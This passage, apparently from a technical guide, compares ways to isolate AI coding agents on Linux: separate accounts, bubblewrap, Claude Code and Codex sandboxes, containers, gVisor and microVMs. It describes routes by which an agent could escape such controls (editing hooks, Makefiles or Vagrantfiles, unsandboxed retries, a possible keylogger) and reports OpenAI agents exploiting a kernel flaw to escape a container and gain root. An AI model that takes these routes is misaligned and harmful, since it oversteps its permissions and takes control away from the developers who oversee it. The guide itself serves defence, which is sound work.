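The agent may also receive secrets when it starts, since a process passes its environment variables and open files to its children, and changing the UID doesn't remove them. The kernel checks permissions when a program opens a file, not at each read, so an agent can use an inherited open file even if its own account lacks permission to open that file.

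By default, `sudo` clears most of the environment and closes every open file except the three that connect a program to its terminal. `su` keeps most of the environment unless the user chooses the option for a full login. jai removes variables whose names match patterns such as `*_TOKEN` and `*_PASSWORD`, which its developers call a best-effort measure. It could miss a variable that holds a database address with a password in it, if the variable's name matches none of the patterns. Removing every variable and adding back the few that the agent needs is safer, and jai's documentation includes a configuration for this. The jai manual also has a short script that closes inherited files.

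### Services that act for other accounts

Many programs use their own rights to carry out requests from other programs. If a service running as alice or root accepts a request from the agent, the kernel checks file permissions against the service's UID, not the agent's.

Services in alice's login session are usually safe from another account because their sockets are mostly in `/run/user/1000`, which only she can open. These include the socket for the session's message bus, which desktop programs use to send each other requests, and, on newer desktops, the socket programs use to draw windows. The older X11 display system admits any program that has a secret cookie, which it keeps in alice's home directory.

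A developer can weaken the boundary by opening one of these for convenience. For example, alice might copy the X11 cookie to the agent's account so that she can paste screenshots into the agent's session. The agent could then type into her other windows, including a terminal that runs as alice. jai's manual suggests instead saving the screenshot to a directory the agent can read.

`ssh-agent` holds a user's SSH keys and signs login requests with them, without ever releasing the keys. But the signatures are enough to log in to another machine. If alice gives the coding agent access to her `ssh-agent` socket, then for as long as that access lasts, the coding agent can log in wherever her keys are valid.

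The Illuminated Computing developer avoids this by using a separate, password-protected key for Claude. But he types the password in Claude's account when he pushes code, and he worries that a future model might install a keylogger to learn it. If he pushed from his own account, he wouldn't have to type it there.

The system's own message bus is harder to close, because every account needs it. Programs use it to contact services that run as root, and each service decides, usually with polkit's help, what a caller may do. In April 2026, Deutsche Telekom's *Pack2TheRoot (CVE-2026-41651)* disclosed an error in PackageKit, a service that installs software on many distributions. The error let any local user install or remove packages without authorisation, and so become root. Several distributions installed PackageKit by default, and the flaw had existed for nearly 12 years, according to SC Media's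 *Pack2TheRoot flaw allows Linux privilege escalation*.

In July 2026 Ubuntu fixed another such flaw, which Deutsche Telekom (2026) had found in the service that manages account settings. An attacker could reach the faulty code only on machines with a non-English language pack. An attacker could exploit either flaw without a setuid program, so the `no_new_privs` flag wouldn't have prevented the attack.

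polkit also grants some rights only to people who are sitting at the machine. An agent under a separate account normally doesn't qualify. But Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in Major Linux Distributions* (2025) describes a flaw, CVE-2025-6018, that let any local user obtain them, and a second flaw that led from there to root.

These cases complicate the plan to replace setuid programs with services. The SUSE Security Team (2026) describes a service that replaces the setuid program `wall`, which sends a message to every user's terminal. A service starts in a clean environment, so the caller can't interfere with it through unexpected environment variables or inherited files, as happened with `pkexec`. It still has to check every request correctly, and PackageKit failed to do so for over a decade. SUSE's team reviews new services, but most of alice's protection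 comes from installing updates and removing services she doesn't use. A sandbox can also block access to services. Zed is a code editor with a built-in agent, and its *Sandboxing* documentation describes a sandbox that stops the agent's commands from opening any Unix sockets, specifically to keep them away from the message bus and container services.

Network ports on the local machine have no owner or mode for the kernel to check. If alice runs a development database on port 5432 without a password, every account on the machine can use it. Developers often omit passwords because nobody outside the machine can connect, but that reason is weaker when an agent has an account on the same machine. Alice can set a password on the database and, like the Illuminated Computing developer, give the agent its own database account. For programs that don't support passwords, the firewall rules for the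 agent's UID can block the port.

### Files the developer runs later

The agent can't start a process with alice's UID, but alice may run code the agent wrote, which then runs with her UID. This risk extends well beyond test suites, because development tools run code from the project where few people expect it.

Zed's documentation gives several examples. If an agent adds a command to a Makefile, the file that tells `make` how to build a project, the command runs outside the sandbox the next time the developer runs `make` in an ordinary terminal. A malicious Rust macro can run even sooner, because the editor's language server executes macros automatically when it checks code in the background as the developer types. Editor settings in the project can also define tasks that run commands. Visual Studio Code asks whether to trust a folder before it runs such tasks, but alice probably trusted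 her own project before the agent changed it.

Because Git's hooks and configuration can run commands, Zed's sandbox never lets the agent's commands write to the project's `.git` directory, even if the developer has approved write access everywhere else. But on Linux, Zed determines what to protect when the sandbox starts, so the agent could later create a `.git` directory in a folder that had none. It could also create a submodule, a repository nested inside the project with its own Git settings. Some shell prompts run Git every time they appear, so the developer might trigger commands in those settings just by entering the directory.

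If alice shares the project through a shared group, a repository that the agent creates inside `/srv/app` belongs to UID 1001, so it fails Git's ownership check when alice tries to use it. With an id-mapped mount, the same repository belongs to alice on her path, and the check passes. The mount solves mixed ownership by removing the record of who created each file, but Git's check relies on that record.

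The agent can leave a symbolic link in the project that points into alice's home directory, and a program she runs on the project may follow it with her rights, much as with links in `/tmp`. The kernel's `protected_symlinks` setting doesn't help, because it covers only directories that everyone can write to, and `/srv/app` is open only to the `dev` group.

A stronger boundary around the agent doesn't remove this risk. The Illuminated Computing developer noticed it when he considered virtual machines. Vagrant, a tool for managing them, shares the project folder with the virtual machine by default. That folder includes the Vagrantfile, which configures the machine and can contain arbitrary code. He wrote that an agent inside could change the file to "leave a surprise there" for the next time he ran Vagrant on his own computer.

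The boundary controls what the agent does while it is running, but it has to let the agent write to the project because alice wants it to. When she later runs `make`, a process with UID 1000 reads a file it has permission to read, so the kernel allows it. To remove the risk at the boundary, she would have to make the project read-only, and the agent could then only suggest changes. Otherwise, she has to control what happens to the files afterwards.

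Zed recommends reviewing changes before committing them, turning off language servers that execute code from the project, and using a shell prompt that doesn't run programs named in a repository. Review is the weakest of these if it comes late, because the editor or `make` may already have run the code. A normal Git diff also omits files that Git ignores, such as downloaded packages and build output, which can contain programs.

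Separate clones help with both problems. When alice fetches the agent's commits into her own copy, Git does not transfer the hooks, configuration or ignored files from the agent's repository. She can read the changes before any of her tools open them. If she also builds and tests the code under the agent's account, it does not run with her rights until she decides to use it herself. Any review can still miss a well-hidden flaw, as it can in code written by a human colleague.

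The defaults below are for a typical Linux desktop on which alice has created an ordinary second account.

| What the accounts share | Main defence | Default state |
|---|---|---|
| `/tmp` and `/var/tmp` | Kernel link settings; a private `/tmp` | Link settings on in Debian testing and Ubuntu; private `/tmp` only for services that opt in |
| Setuid programs | Prompt updates; `no_new_privs`; limiting who may run them | Every account can run `sudo` and `pkexec`; the flag is off |
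| `sudo` rules and the `docker` group | Leaving the agent out of both | A new account has neither |
| World-readable files | Stricter modes; keeping secrets elsewhere | Most files outside home directories are readable |
| Environment variables and open files | A clean environment; closing files | `sudo` removes most; plain `su` keeps most variables |
| Alice's desktop session and `ssh-agent` | Keeping their sockets and cookies private | Closed to other accounts |
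| System services that run as root | Prompt updates; removing unused services; hiding sockets | Open to every account, subject to each service's own checks |
| Local network ports | Passwords; firewall rules for the agent's UID | Open to every account |
| The project's files | Separate clones; early review; running code as the agent | Git checks who owns a repository; nothing checks what alice builds or runs |

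## Bubblewrap and the sandboxes built into coding agents

When the agent's account tries to open alice's cloud credentials, the kernel finds her home directory, compares the IDs and returns "Permission denied". A namespace sandbox can leave her home directory out of the agent's view, so the same attempt returns "No such file or directory", even if the credentials file has mode 644.

The two approaches also fail differently when alice forgets something. A separate account can reach any part of the disk that permissions don't block, so a password in a world-readable file stays exposed until she notices. Bubblewrap starts with an empty file system that contains only what she adds. If she forgets a directory, a tool usually stops working and she finds out at once. She loses that advantage if she adds the whole disk. Claude Code and Codex both use bubblewrap on Linux, and by default both let the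 agent's commands read almost everything the developer can.

### A minimal bubblewrap sandbox

Alice could run her project's tests in a sandbox like this, from her own account and without root:

```
bwrap --unshare-all --unshare-user --disable-userns \
  --ro-bind /usr /usr \
  --symlink usr/bin /bin --symlink usr/lib /lib --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
  --proc /proc --dev /dev --tmpfs /tmp \
  --bind /srv/app /srv/app --chdir /srv/app \
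  --clearenv --setenv PATH /usr/bin --setenv HOME /tmp \
  --new-session --die-with-parent \
  make test
```

Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)* documents each option. Together they have the following effects:

1. A new user namespace gives `bwrap` the rights it needs to mount directories, which normally belong to root. Those rights apply only inside the namespace.
2. A new mount namespace, which is a private arrangement of directories, starts with an empty root held in memory. `bwrap` makes `/usr` appear there read-only and `/srv/app` appear writable. These are the real directories, not copies.
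3. A new process namespace and a fresh `/proc` show only the sandbox's own processes.
4. `/tmp` is private and disappears when the last process exits.
5. A new network namespace contains only a loopback device, through which the sandbox can connect to itself.
6. `bwrap` clears the environment, gives up its special rights, sets the `no_new_privs` flag and starts `make test`.

The command will probably need additions. On Debian and Ubuntu, for example, `cc` is a link that passes through `/etc/alternatives`, so a C build fails until alice makes that directory visible too.

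Other omissions cause no error. Without `--new-session`, a sandboxed program may be able to send keystrokes to alice's terminal, where her own shell would run them. The manual recommends either this option or a filter that blocks the system call involved. Bubblewrap's README says that the tool isn't a ready-made sandbox and that protection is "entirely determined by the arguments".

This sandbox has no network access, which works for a test run but not for a harness that has to contact a model provider. Adding `--share-net`, as McCanna did, gives the sandbox full access to the host's network. A narrower solution is to run a filtering proxy outside the sandbox and expose a single Unix socket inside it. A small relay then passes traffic through that socket to the proxy.

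### Whose rights the sandboxed process has

Inside the sandbox, `make` still runs as alice. Bubblewrap's `--uid` option can show the process a different user ID, but the kernel translates it back to 1000 when it checks access to a file. A process can also appear to be root inside its namespace. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* calls that state "fictitious", because the real user's permissions still apply.

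Sharing a project is therefore easy, but if the sandbox exposes a private file, file permissions no longer protect it. If alice makes her whole home directory visible so that one tool can find its settings, she also exposes her SSH keys and cloud credentials. Mounting the directory read-only stops the agent from changing those files, but the agent can still copy them.

A read-only mount also doesn't prevent a program from connecting to a Unix socket. Alice's desktop services keep their sockets in `/run/user/1000`, which the agent's account can't access but any program running with her UID can. Bubblewrap's README warns that a program with access to the message bus can have systemd run commands outside the sandbox. Alice has to hide such sockets or block them with seccomp, a kernel feature that filters system calls.

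OpenAI's Codex had a similar problem. The helper processes that connect its sandbox to the network proxy ran with the same UID as the sandboxed commands, so a command could potentially inspect or change a helper's memory. According to *codex-linux-sandbox*, OpenAI protected the helpers' memory and blocked the relevant system calls in April 2026. With separate UIDs, the kernel's ordinary ptrace check would have denied the commands access to that memory.

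### Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and a developer turns it on with the command `/sandbox`. According to Anthropic's documentation, shell commands can then write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any other directories the developer adds. They can read the entire computer except paths the developer denies, and Anthropic supplies no default list of credential files to deny. On macOS, Claude Code and Codex use Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox framework, instead of bubblewrap.

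On Linux, each command runs in a network namespace with no outside connection. A relay program called socat carries the command's traffic to a proxy, which checks host names against a list of allowed hosts that starts empty. Environment variables tell programs to use the proxy. A program that ignores these variables can't connect to anything outside, whereas in OpenAI's first Windows prototype it could. The restriction also breaks plain `ssh` and most database drivers.

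Each command also has its own localhost, so the agent's tests can't connect directly to alice's development database on port 5432. If the agent had a separate user account, she could open just that port with a firewall rule for its UID. With the sandbox, she has to exclude the test command, which removes all the sandbox's file and network limits on that command.

With the default settings, the first step of the phishing prompt from Anthropic's exercise would succeed, because a sandboxed command can read `~/.aws/credentials`. The proxy would stop the upload to an unfamiliar host and ask the developer for approval, but a developer who trusted the email enough to paste the prompt might also approve the host.

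Developers can close this gap by denying reads of the credentials file or the whole home directory. Anthropic also offers masking, in which a command sees a placeholder and the proxy inserts the real credential into traffic bound for chosen hosts. Like sshd's child process, the agent never receives the secret but can still use it for anything those hosts allow. Masking requires the proxy to decrypt traffic, which is an experimental feature. On macOS, Claude Code blocks access to a masked file instead of replacing its contents.

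Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, which would cut a session's prompts from 50 to eight. Developers might also read the remaining prompts more carefully, since Anthropic's testers were more likely to refuse a dangerous command early in a session. The 84% figure doesn't measure how many accidents or thefts the sandbox prevented. It is good evidence that the sandbox is less annoying than prompts, which matters because people turn off defences that annoy them.

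### What runs outside Claude Code's sandbox

The sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude's built-in tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages run in the harness. If alice denies sandboxed commands access to `~/.aws`, a shell command can't open the credentials file, but the built-in Read tool still can unless a separate permission rule forbids it. Similarly, the list of allowed domains doesn't limit the web-fetching tool.

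Hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points, have the developer's full access. Local MCP servers, which are helper programs that give the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol, have the same access. An agent that could edit a hook could therefore escape the sandbox, so Claude Code blocks sandboxed commands from writing to its configuration files, even those inside the project. It also protects Git's hooks and configuration and the settings of common editors.

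If a shell command fails inside the sandbox, Claude can also ask to rerun it outside. The permission mode normally determines who approves the retry.

| Permission mode | What happens to the retry |
|---|---|
| Manual, or automatic acceptance of edits | Claude Code asks the developer |
| Auto | A second model reviews the command |
| "Don't ask" | Claude Code refuses |
| Bypass permissions | The command runs without a prompt |

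A standing permission rule can bypass this approval. If alice has a rule that allows `curl`, it also approves an unsandboxed retry of `curl`. Many standing rules allow interpreters. Under such a rule, if the sandbox blocks a Python script the agent wrote, the agent could rerun it with the developer's full rights without asking.

In the mode that bypasses permissions, the proxy also lets commands reach hosts outside the allowed list unless the developer has locked the list. This makes the sandbox weakest for developers who bypass permissions, although they rely on it most. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that the sandbox isn't enough by itself for fully unattended work.

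Developers can turn off the retry with the setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands`. They may also want to change `failIfUnavailable`, because by default Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed if a required package is missing. Neither setting covers commands on the exclusion list. If an excluded command runs a script from the project, Claude can edit the script and then run it outside the sandbox.

Anthropic's sandbox runtime avoids many of these exceptions by wrapping the whole Claude Code process, including its file tools, hooks and local servers. It is still a beta release and needs careful configuration. For example, Claude Code has to write to its own settings directory, where it could add a hook that runs outside the sandbox in the next session, so Anthropic advises denying writes to the configuration files in that directory.

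Starting the harness with `sudo -u agent` also puts all these processes behind one boundary. Claude can still retry a command outside the sandbox, but the command then runs with UID 1001.

### Code that ran before the trust prompt

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in code that Claude Code ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, a developer cloned a repository to review somebody's changes, and the repository contained a Claude Code settings file in which an attacker had defined a hook. Claude Code read the file during startup and ran the hook before asking whether the developer trusted the folder.

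Anthropic describes the other two cases as structurally similar. It fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it parses or acts on a project's configuration. Anthropic recommends being as cautious about opening a project as about a request from the Internet.

Better sandboxing of shell commands wouldn't have helped, because the harness was running with the developer's rights and hadn't yet set up a boundary. The first sshd flaw of 2024 similarly affected code outside the unprivileged child. If alice starts the harness as `agent`, the kernel applies the account's limits before the harness reads its first file. A malicious hook could still steal tokens from the agent's account and damage the project, but it couldn't open alice's home directory. She would lose this protection if she ran the harness as herself and only the agent's commands as `agent`.

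Project files can also affect the sandbox after startup. Before version 2.1.285, a repository's settings could turn the unsandboxed retry back on even if the developer had turned it off in their user settings. A repository can still exclude commands from the sandbox unless the developer or an administrator has enforced stricter settings. Excluded commands go through the usual permission checks, but a developer who skips those checks has to trust the repository's author to configure the sandbox.

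Anthropic contrasts Claude Code with the first version of Cowork, which ran entirely inside a virtual machine. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and an injected prompt or a tired user can cause it to run a command unsandboxed. No process in that version of Cowork could grant such an exception. A separate account for the agent has the same advantage as long as the agent has no `sudo` rights, but alice then has to switch accounts herself whenever a task needs more access.

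### Codex, Landlock and seccomp

Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. On Linux it mounts the whole disk read-only, then the workspace writable on top, and then the project's `.git` and `.codex` directories read-only on top of that. It also blocks network access by default.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists `/tmp` as part of the writable workspace. This is alice's ordinary `/tmp`, not a private one, and the sticky bit doesn't protect her files there from a process running under her own UID.

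To keep files confidential, a developer can choose a profile that blocks reads everywhere on the disk except the workspace and a minimal set of system paths. A profile can also block files by pattern, such as every file whose name ends in `.env`. Codex searches for matching files before it starts the sandbox and masks them. A pattern is less likely to miss an `.env` file than McCanna's method, which required him to name each one. But it doesn't protect a password in a file called `settings.yaml`, or an `.env` file in a directory deeper than Codex searches.

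Codex is stricter than Claude Code when it can't apply the sandbox. OpenAI states that Codex refuses to run a command on macOS if Seatbelt can't enforce the chosen policy, and that it refuses unsupported policies on Linux. But in Codex, as in Claude Code, separate controls apply to MCP servers and to commands that someone has approved to run outside the sandbox.

*OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes an earlier Linux sandbox for Codex that used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to restrict network access. Landlock lets an unprivileged process give up access to parts of the file system. The process lists the kinds of access to restrict, names the directories where they are still allowed, and applies the rules to itself. Its child processes inherit the rules and can't remove them.

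With Landlock, as with a separate account, the agent can see that a file exists, but the kernel blocks it from opening the file. Unlike an account, Landlock works within a single UID and needs no root access to set up. It also doesn't need a user namespace, so it can work on systems that prevent bubblewrap from creating one.

Seccomp can't replace Landlock for protecting files. A seccomp filter can check a system call's number and the raw values of its arguments, but it can't read a file name that an argument points to. It can therefore stop a program from creating network sockets, but it can't allow access to `/srv/app` while blocking access to `~/.aws`.

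OpenAI made bubblewrap the default sandbox for Codex in March 2026 and kept Landlock as a fallback, probably because bubblewrap makes it easier to keep a project writable but its `.git` directory read-only. Landlock's rules grant access to a directory and everything below it, with no simple way to exclude part of it, whereas bubblewrap can mount a read-only directory over part of a writable one. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex still uses bubblewrap for policies with such exceptions, even when a user has selected the Landlock fallback.

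### The dispute over user namespaces

Unprivileged user namespaces let a program build a sandbox without root. Before Linux distributions commonly allowed them, bubblewrap could run as a setuid program, with the risks that `sudo` and `pkexec` also carry. In 2023, Ubuntu described user namespaces as a replacement for many uses of setuid programs. Web browsers also use these namespaces to isolate the code that handles web pages.

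The objection is that a process with root-like rights inside a namespace can reach parts of the kernel that normally only root can use, such as the code that mounts file systems or configures firewalls. If that code has a bug, an ordinary user may be able to exploit it to become root on the whole machine. Ubuntu refers to a "long history" of attackers using user namespaces this way.

Ubuntu introduced a restriction on user namespaces in version 23.10 and turned it on by default in 24.04. It uses AppArmor, a security module that applies a separate profile to each program. According to the release text that Openwall (2024) reproduces, an ordinary program can still create a user namespace but can't use any special rights inside it. Ubuntu supplies profiles that exempt common programs such as Google Chrome.

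Ubuntu's developers at first planned not to exempt bubblewrap from the restriction on unprivileged user namespaces. Launchpad's *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default* explains that `bwrap` can start any program in a new namespace, so a malicious program could use it to get around the restriction. Ubuntu later developed a profile for the installed copy of `bwrap`. In March 2026, Codex's sandbox failed on affected machines because OpenAI had begun to ship its own copy, which the profile didn't cover. OpenAI fixed this by making Codex prefer the system's copy.

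Where Ubuntu still blocks the sandbox, Anthropic recommends adding a profile that exempts `bwrap` from the restriction, while OpenAI suggests turning the restriction off for the whole machine. Anthropic's option is better for a developer who wants to keep the restriction on other programs.

The restriction is also imperfect. Qualys found three ways around it, including using exempted programs to run other programs. Ubuntu published extra settings to block some of these routes, and argues that partial protection is better than none. AppArmor itself has also had flaws. Ubuntu's *CrackArmor* (2026) lists nine. Exploiting any of them requires access to a local account, which alice's agent would have.

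A separate account doesn't need user namespaces, so alice can leave Ubuntu's restriction on. On a distribution without that restriction, an agent with UID 1001 can create user namespaces and reach the same kernel code. With the `--disable-userns` option, Bubblewrap (`bwrap`) uses a user namespace to build the sandbox and then stops the program inside from creating more. Which arrangement is safer therefore depends on which programs can still create user namespaces once the agent is running.

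Bubblewrap 0.12.0, released in August 2026, commits the project to user namespaces by dropping support for running as a setuid program. McVittie (2026) explains that essentially all modern distributions make setuid unnecessary. The release also fixed a flaw in how `bwrap` followed symbolic links. If a framework mounted other directories inside one that a sandboxed program controlled, the program could use links there to make `bwrap` create files on the host (Debian, 2026). Coding sandboxes also mount protected paths inside a writable project, so their users have good reason to install the update.

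### Choosing between bubblewrap and an account

The table compares alice's `agent` account with a bubblewrap sandbox that shows only the project and the necessary tools. Both run the whole harness.

| | Separate account | Bubblewrap |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Agent can change the project, its own home and files open to everyone | Agent can change only directories that alice mounts writable |
| Confidentiality | Alice's closed home is unreadable; world-readable files elsewhere are not protected | Unlisted files are invisible; listed files are open with alice's own rights |
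| Network | Open until root adds firewall rules | None, or only a proxy, without root |
| Set-up effort | Root access once; shared permissions; tools installed again for the agent | No root unless the system restricts namespaces; every necessary path listed |
| Likely mistakes | A home directory left open, a secret in a shared file, membership of the `docker` group | A whole home directory on the list, a visible service socket, `--share-net` |

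Bubblewrap is stronger on all three kinds of protection if alice keeps the list short. That is hard to do while she works on several projects with different tools. When a build breaks, the easiest fix is to expose a larger directory, which also exposes any private files in it.

A separate account protects alice's credentials better than the default settings of Claude Code and Codex, which leave them readable. Those sandboxes are better at restricting network access, which a new account does not limit. Alice can combine the two by starting Claude Code as `agent` and turning on its sandbox. The account then restricts the file tools, hooks and unsandboxed retries, while the sandbox limits the domains that shell commands can reach and protects the repository's hooks from those commands. jai's strict mode combines a separate UID with namespaces but leaves the network open.

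## Containers, microVMs and the shared kernel

A container combines the namespaces that bubblewrap uses with its own file system. An agent that looks in `/etc` finds the container's configuration files instead of the host's, so it can't read a password in a world-readable file on alice's machine. But programs in the container make their system calls to the same kernel as alice's own programs. A microVM, a small virtual machine built to start quickly, has its own kernel, which makes it much harder to break out of but somewhat less convenient to work in.

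### What a container adds to an account

Alice could run her project's tests in a container like this:

```
docker run --rm -it --network none \
  --user 1000:1000 --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --memory 4g --pids-limit 512 \
  -v /srv/app:/srv/app -w /srv/app \
  app-tools make test
```

Here `app-tools` is an image, a packaged file system with the compilers and libraries the project needs. Docker's background service does the following:

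1. It puts an empty writable layer over the image. Changes go into that layer, and `--rm` deletes it when the command ends.
2. It creates namespaces, so the container has its own process list and a network that contains only a loopback device.
3. It makes the real `/srv/app` visible at the same path. Changes there last.
4. It takes away root's special rights, sets the `no_new_privs` flag and installs a seccomp filter that blocks a few dozen risky or obsolete system calls.
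5. It limits memory and the number of processes, which a new account doesn't do by itself.
6. It starts `make test` with UID 1000.

With a container image, alice doesn't have to install every tool again for a second account or list every path for bubblewrap, and her colleagues can use the same image. If the agent ruins the installed software, she can start a fresh container.

In Docker's usual set-up on Linux, UID 1000 in the container is also UID 1000 on the host. If alice leaves out `--user`, many images run their programs as root. The files those programs create in `/srv/app` then belong to root (UID 0), and she can't edit them from her own account.

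Anthropic documents a development container (dev container) for Claude Code. An editor connects to it, so the terminal, language servers and build tools all run inside. This addresses one of the risks listed in Zed's documentation, a malicious Rust macro that runs when the editor checks the code. The macro would run inside the container too. Alice loses this benefit if she opens the project in an editor that isn't connected to the container.

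The dev container protects less against theft. Anthropic warns that if the developer turns off permission prompts, a malicious project can still send out anything the container can reach, including Claude Code's own login token. It recommends using dev containers only with trusted repositories. Its example configuration includes a firewall script and gives the container two extra networking privileges to run it.

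### What a mount can give away

As in bubblewrap, programs in the container run with alice's UID, so they can read her credentials if she mounts her home directory there. Anthropic therefore advises against mounting `~/.ssh` or cloud credential files, and suggests tokens that expire soon or work for only one repository.

Alice could instead start the container with the `dev` group and UID 1001, the UID of her `agent` account. The kernel would then compare 1001 with the owner of her home directory and refuse access, as it does outside a container. The container already hides files she hasn't mounted, and the UID would also protect some of those she mounts by mistake.

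Mounting the Docker service's own socket is worse, because it gives the agent the same power as membership of the `docker` group, even if alice mounts the socket read-only. Developers mount it so that an agent can build images or start a test database. For the database, alice can instead start the container herself and give the agent only a network connection to it.

A dev container's definition is also inside the project, in the `.devcontainer` directory. Anthropic notes that anyone who can write to the repository can remove a company policy set there. The agent can normally write to that directory, so it could also add a mount that takes effect the next time alice rebuilds the container. She should read any changes to the directory before rebuilding, or mount it read-only.

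### One kernel for every account and container

A separate account, bubblewrap and an ordinary container all depend on the host's kernel to block forbidden requests. A process that exploits a kernel flaw may be able to become root, and permission bits then no longer restrain it. Some flaws also let it escape its namespaces. Linux has always had such flaws, but researchers found many serious ones in 2026, often with AI.

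Copy Fail, a Linux kernel vulnerability, became public on 29 April. According to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), it let an ordinary user become root on most distributions released since 2017, and an attacker in a compromised container could use it to reach the host. The kernel's security team received the report on 23 March, and developers committed a fix on 1 April. But each distribution has to add the fix to its own kernels, and the researchers confirmed that Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat and SUSE kernels were vulnerable. A working exploit was public within a day of the announcement, and reports of real attacks had appeared by 30 April. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* credits the discovery to Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori, who used AI-assisted analysis.

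Dirty Frag followed in early May, this time with no patch available. A reader's comment under Schneier's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* quotes a report in The Register in which the researcher says somebody broke the embargo before any distribution was ready. Other fixes were slow to arrive. Oliver Sieber of Exodus Intelligence found a flaw in early 2025 that affected Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat, but its CVE number dates from 2026, and TechRadar's *A single character could be enough to let hackers crack your Linux* reports that distributions released their fixes unevenly.

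The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists nine vulnerabilities for the period from Copy Fail to early July. All nine have public exploit code, and all now have patches. Attackers used two of them, Copy Fail and Bad Epoll.

How much a container's system-call filter helps depends on where the flaw is. Copy Fail was in an interface to the kernel's encryption code that few programs need, so administrators could disable the module involved while they waited for a fix. GhostLock was in the code for futexes, which multithreaded programs use constantly to coordinate their threads, so a filter that blocked futexes outright would break most software. Whittaker (2026), in *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011*, reports that an AI tool from Nebula Security found GhostLock, and that the exploit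 made a local user root in about five seconds and worked 97% of the time. Attackers could also use the flaw to escape from a container.

Finding such flaws also takes less experience than it used to. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* describes a flaw that an intern at the security firm STAR Labs found with AI the first time he worked on the kernel. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single $1.2 million run in which agents confirmed 948 flaws that let a local user gain extra rights, and wrote patches for them. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at roughly $1,280 per flaw and says the agents also built a working exploit for each.

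Every fix that reaches alice's machine removes a way for her agent to become root, but flaws sometimes become public before they are fixed. Mascellino (2026), in *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public*, reported six newly public flaws in October, one of which had a working root exploit and no fix in the kernel.

Most kernel flaws are less alarming than these. In *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*, Sultan (2026) reviewed 481 of them in late July and judged that, in general, none needed an emergency patch, although a few were urgent for particular kinds of machine. A flaw that only a local user can exploit is a modest worry on a laptop with one careful user, but it matters more when a coding agent runs programs on that laptop all day.

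In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents used a known kernel flaw to escape a container and gain root on the host machine, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems*. CISA later told US federal agencies to fix the flaw by 30 August.

Alice's main defence is to install kernel updates and restart, because a new kernel normally takes effect only after a restart. Blocking outside network access also helps against injected text that tells the agent to download a published exploit, though it helps less against a model that can write an exploit itself.

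### gVisor's substitute kernel

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, keeps the container but puts another program between it and the host's kernel. This program does much of a kernel's work while running as an ordinary process. When the agent's code makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and carries it out itself where it can, turning to the host only for a limited set of calls. A seccomp filter stops gVisor from making any others. An attacker therefore usually has to exploit a flaw in gVisor first, and then find a flaw in the host's kernel that gVisor's few permitted calls can still reach.

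The extra step makes system calls slower. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) calls the slowdown measurable but gives no number. It is greatest for programs that make many small requests, such as compilers and package managers, which open thousands of files. Some programs also fail because gVisor doesn't implement everything Linux does.

Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs in claude.ai, its chat service. The code runs on Anthropic's servers, in a container that lasts for one session and can't access the user's files. The user's laptop isn't at risk, so the boundary serves to protect Anthropic's infrastructure and isolate its customers from one another. Anthropic put most of its review effort into the parts it had written itself, because well-resourced attackers had been testing gVisor and seccomp since long before coding agents existed.

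### What a microVM changes

A virtual machine has its own kernel, called the guest kernel. When an agent in the virtual machine opens a file, the guest kernel checks the permissions and finds the file on a virtual disk. The host receives only requests to read or write blocks of that disk. A host program called the virtual machine monitor handles them with help from the processor, which has a special mode for running guests. An agent that exploits Copy Fail in the virtual machine becomes root in the guest, which contains only what alice gave it.

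A conventional virtual machine imitates much of a PC's hardware. The code for each imitated device handles input from the guest, so a bug in that code might let the guest escape. A microVM has far fewer devices. Firecracker, which Amazon built for its cloud services, offers little more than disks, a network card, a console and a direct channel to the host. Sharing a project directory live with the guest requires another device to create, rename and delete files on the guest's behalf, which adds code that an attacker can target.

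Unlike a microVM, a separate Unix account needs no boot or memory allotment. Ghosh, citing earlier work, puts Firecracker's boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds, but the kernel's boot is a small part of a developer's wait. The main test of Ghosh's own system, which downloads an image, boots a microVM and runs 13 checks in it, takes 28.5 seconds. Docker says the first run of its microVM product takes about a minute and later runs start in seconds. Its example allots four processors and 4 GB of memory to one agent.

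Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, treats containers as weaker than microVMs and notes that commercial services such as E2B and Vercel Sandbox run customers' agents in microVMs. macOS's Seatbelt shares the host's kernel but enforces a strict policy, and Prasakis leaves that comparison to future work because the answer depends on the threat.

### Escapes from a virtual machine

Virtual machines also have flaws. In July 2026 a researcher disclosed Januscape, a flaw in KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* says the flaw dates back 16 years and reports no known attacks. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports that a guest could gain root on its host. The size of Google's payment suggests that such escapes are rare, or at least that Google strongly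 wants them reported.

Two conditions limited who was at risk. Arnold (2026) explained to Ubuntu users in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* that the host had to let its guests run their own virtual machines, which few coding agents need. The attacker also had to be root in the guest or be able to load code into its kernel.

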